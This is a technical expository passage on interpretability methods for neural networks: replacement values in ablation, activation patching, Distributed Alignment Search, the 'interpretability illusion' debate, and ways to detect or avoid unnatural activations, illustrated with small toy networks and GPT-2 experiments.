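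If we set $a$ to zero, the pattern $(4,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$, and the output rises from 4 to 6. The pattern $(8,8)$ becomes $(0,8)$, and the output rises from 8 to 14. The influence is $(2^2 + 6^2)/2 = 20$. If we instead copy $a$ from a random input, nothing changes half the time. Otherwise we get $(8,4)$, which raises the output by 4, or $(4,8)$, which raises it by 2. The influence is then $(0 + 4^2 + 0 + 2^2)/4 = 5$. The table also includes replacing $a$ with its mean and with the constant that changes the output least.

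| Replacement for $a$ | Output when $b = 4$ (normally 4) | Output when $b = 8$ (normally 8) | Influence of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Value from a random input | 4 or 8 | 8 or 10 | 5 |
| Mean (6) | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Fitted constant (5) | 5 | 9 | 1 |

All four methods are causal, since they assign zero influence to a unit that the later layers don't use. But none of them is faithful to the data distribution. Deleting the second term of $g$ doesn't change the output for any input, yet it changes the four influences to 40, 8, 4 and 4.

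Zero can be far outside a unit's natural range, as it is here. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Suppose a third unit is 10 for every input, and the network adds it to the output. Zeroing gives this unit an influence of 100, while the other three methods leave it at 10 and give it no influence. Zeroing is still the right choice if you plan to delete the unit, but it doesn't measure how much information the unit carries about the input.

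The mean is a milder replacement, but it may be a value the unit never takes, such as 6. Copying the value from a random input applies QII's replacement step to a unit, so the copied value is natural for that unit but may not fit the other units' values. Copying $a$ and $b$ together would give a natural pattern but would measure only their joint influence.

A common refinement, counterfactual ablation, copies the unit's value from an input that differs only in the detail under study, such as the names in a sentence. The copied value fits the unchanged activations better. However, someone has to construct such an input for every original, which is hard for tasks less regular than swapping names.

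### Fitting the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the fitted constant in the last row of the table. They argued that a replacement can change the output by deleting information that the unit carried about the input and, in some cases, by also inserting false information, which they called spoofing. Spoofing can make the network treat one input as another, or put the network into a state that never occurred in training. They wanted to measure only the effect of the deletion.

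Let $M(x)$ be the network's normal output and $M_A(x, a)$ its output when the activation of component $A$ is $a$. Optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a),\ M(X))\big],$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two outputs differ. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a smaller average loss. A random replacement's loss is an average of the losses for different constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Since all such replacements remove the same information, Li and Janson attributed any loss above the minimum to spoofing.

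Optimal ablation was tested on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zeroing, 18% of the loss from copying and 33% of the loss from using the mean. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components had the highest rank correlation with counterfactual ablation's, at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zeroing and about 0.83 for the mean and for copying.

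These results suggest that the cruder replacements mostly measure disruption. But the least harmful constant may be a value the component never takes. In the two-unit example, that constant is 5, which $a$ never equals, and the pattern $(5,8)$ switches on the normally unused second term of $g$. The influence is so small because of that term. Without it, the best constant gives an influence of 4. Optimal ablation therefore measures how well the network could do without the component, which was Li and Janson's question, but the result may depend on a part of the network that normally does nothing.

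### Derivatives at natural activations

Distributional influence avoids unnatural patterns by averaging derivatives at the activations that real inputs produce. At both $(4,4)$ and $(8,8)$, the derivative of $g$ is 1 with respect to $a$ and 0 with respect to $b$. Deleting the second term doesn't change these values.

As with input features, the derivatives are reliable only for small changes. Judging by them, lowering $a$ from 8 to 4 would lower the output by 4, but it raises the output by 2. Li and Janson made this objection to Leino and colleagues' measure and to conductance, adding that averaging over many inputs doesn't remove the problem. The objection is a good reason to use ablation to predict the effect of removing a component. It is a weaker reason to use ablation to explain how the network normally works, because the large change in this example produces a state that never occurs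 in normal operation.

### Choices that change the conclusion

Activation patching usually compares two prompts, one "clean" and one "corrupted". Researchers run the model on both, then rerun it on the corrupted prompt with one component's activation copied from the clean run. If copying a component's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", that component seems important for recalling the location.

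Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of making the corrupted prompt. One adds strong random noise to the vectors that represent the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones. They tested both on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the model retrieves facts there, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped words. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

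They found signs that the noise disrupts the model in other ways. In the sentences about Mary and John, some attention heads copy the correct name to the output. These heads normally gave that name 0.58 of their attention. With swapped words they attended to the other name, but with noise they divided their attention between the two, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the activations of the heads that direct these copying heads recovered all of the model's normal preference for the right name with swapped words, but only about half of it with noise.

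Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative. Noise didn't always exaggerate the peak, and in some arithmetic tasks the peak was sharper with swapped words. Their recommendation to swap words is sensible, but swapping them ensures only that both prompts are natural. The final run still combines activations from two prompts, and it may be a combination that no prompt produces.

The replacement value also matters in more recent work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies circuits, which are small sets of components that can perform a task by themselves. When the rest of the network received values copied from other inputs, circuits found on one group of inputs worked slightly better on that group than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model tested, but it vanished when the rest of the network was set to zero and wasn't significant in any model when the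 rest was set to its mean. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the copied activations rather than real specialisation. Zeroing also destroyed nearly all accuracy in the larger models, so zeroing alone would have left little accuracy to compare there.

### Copying along a direction

A network may store a piece of information as a direction in the space of activations, spread over many units. An analyst can then copy only the position along that direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for inputs $A$ and $B$, the new activation for $B$ is

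$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) looks for such a direction by training. The analyst first proposes a simple program to describe the network, with variables such as "which name comes first". DAS then searches for a direction along which copying has the same effect on the output as changing the variable in the program. Researchers call the copying an interchange intervention, and the proposed match between program and network a causal abstraction. The usual score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the program's. It doesn't measure whether the new activation could occur naturally.

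Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that DAS can find a direction the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has three units with activations $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$, and the output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals the input. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. The third unit produces the output.

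The activations for $x = 1$ are $(1, 0, 1)$. Copying from $x = 5$ along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes them to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The variation in the disconnected unit has switched on the dormant one, which makes this direction look as if it carries the input.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched an MLP (a block of units that processes each word separately) for a direction that carries the order of the two names. Earlier research had found this MLP unimportant for the task. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the percentage reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

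| What they copied | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, copying the activation along one direction had a much larger effect than copying the whole activation, and most of that effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and recommended looking for directions in the residual stream instead, because all the information has to pass through it.

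Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the test as well as the name. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit is the one that everyone agrees is genuine. But part of that direction is also disconnected, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. If we remove this part before copying from $x = 5$ to $x = 1$, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction.

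Wu and colleagues also considered the MLP result too weak to need explaining. Copying along the direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they took to mean that DAS had found nothing. They noted that the percentage in the table can be large when behaviour hardly changes, for example if a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But here the model normally favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 47% reduction in the log odds brings that down to about 6 to 1, which is a real effect even though it rarely changes the answer.

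The objection to the test is right, so a disconnected part doesn't prove that a direction is illusory. But Makelov and colleagues had better evidence. Copying all of the MLP's activations had no effect in the intended direction, although those activations formed a natural pattern for the MLP. They could also find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction can't show that the trained MLP uses the variable.

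Wu and colleagues also wrote that interchange interventions keep activations natural by construction. This isn't true when an intervention copies only part of a layer. In the three-unit network, every natural pattern has the form $(x, 0, x)$, but copying only the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$. The genuine direction and the misleading one both produce unnatural patterns, so we can't tell them apart by unnaturalness alone.

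### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues addressed this by asking how an unnatural activation affects the later layers. The pattern $(1, 0, 5)$ is harmless in their sense, because the first unit has no effect on the later layer, whose output is the same as for the natural $(5, 0, 5)$. The pattern $(3, 2, 1)$ is harmful to a claim about how the network normally works, because it activates a unit that stays at zero on natural inputs.

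Their own example involves adding the average difference between two classes to an activation. Two inputs of class A give $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and two of class B give $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The average difference is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B pattern gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network now answers "A". One of the units in the next layer computes

$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

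which is zero for all four natural patterns but 0.5 for the new one. No other unit in that layer is active, so the answer comes entirely from a unit that real inputs of class A never use.

Grant and colleagues then moved the new pattern to the nearest mixture of the two A patterns, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. The network no longer answered "A", which they took as confirmation that the unnatural activation had caused the switch. This check is weaker evidence than the silent unit, because the mixture is not a natural pattern either. It lies halfway between two inputs of class A, but the network doesn't classify it as A.

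An unnatural activation can also have a delayed effect. In an extension of the example, a context value from elsewhere in the network can produce a third answer, "C". After the intervention, the network answers "A" when the context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without the intervention, no context value below 1 produces "C". Someone who tests only low context values would wrongly conclude that the intervention only changes "B" to "A".

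Grant and colleagues also measured how far real interventions move activations. They tested average differences, DAS, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. In each case, the difference between the new and natural activations was larger than the difference between two samples of natural activations. They acknowledged that this doesn't invalidate the methods.

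To reduce the divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that draws each new activation towards the average of natural activations with the desired variable values. On artificial data, training with the penalty alone cut the distance between new and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with slightly higher accuracy than ordinary DAS. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. But a new activation can be closer to natural ones and still activate a silent unit, and they had no general way to recognise harmful cases.

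### Detecting and avoiding unnatural activations

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) tries to automate the distinction. It fits a normal distribution to a component's natural activations and flags any new activation more than 2 units from the mean, with distance adjusted for the activations' spread and correlation. It treats a flagged activation as harmful if it changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference between the two responses being compared.

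Both thresholds are doubtful. With 768 normally distributed activations, a typical natural pattern is about 28 units from the average on this scale, so the first threshold would flag nearly everything. Under the second, a large effect counts as a sign of harm, but copying an important activation should have a large effect. The second threshold would also miss delayed effects like the one in the A, B and C example.

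*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions on Gemma 3, a Google model, changed the lengths of activations by at most 10% and kept their cosine similarity to the originals (1 means the same direction) above 0.99. Among natural pairs, 95% had a similarity of at least 0.997, so an intervention at 0.99 would be unusual, although the paper describes the changes as well within natural variation. Reporting these figures is still useful because readers can compare the interventions with real activations.

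Requiring a modified activation to exactly match one that some prompt produces would be too strict. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector to a language model's activation almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces. This is true even of a tiny vector, so the theorem can't be used to predict how differently the model will behave.

A better test of detectors needs cases where the experimenter knows which interventions are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates such cases by adding pathways to a trained model. These pathways have no effect on the benchmark prompts, and any intervention that works through one is harmful by design. The paper scores detectors on whether they recognise these interventions as harmful.

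Other researchers try to keep the altered activations natural. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a generative model on a language model's activations and uses it to pull altered activations back towards natural ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curve through natural activations for ordered concepts such as the days of the week. Moving an activation along the curve changed the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while moving it in a straight line produced answers unlike the model's normal ones.

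These methods are useful for changing the model's behaviour without disrupting it, but less useful for finding out which of two units the model relies on. They have the same limit as confined interventions on input features. In the two-unit network, the only natural alternative to $(4,4)$ is $(8,8)$, which changes both units together.
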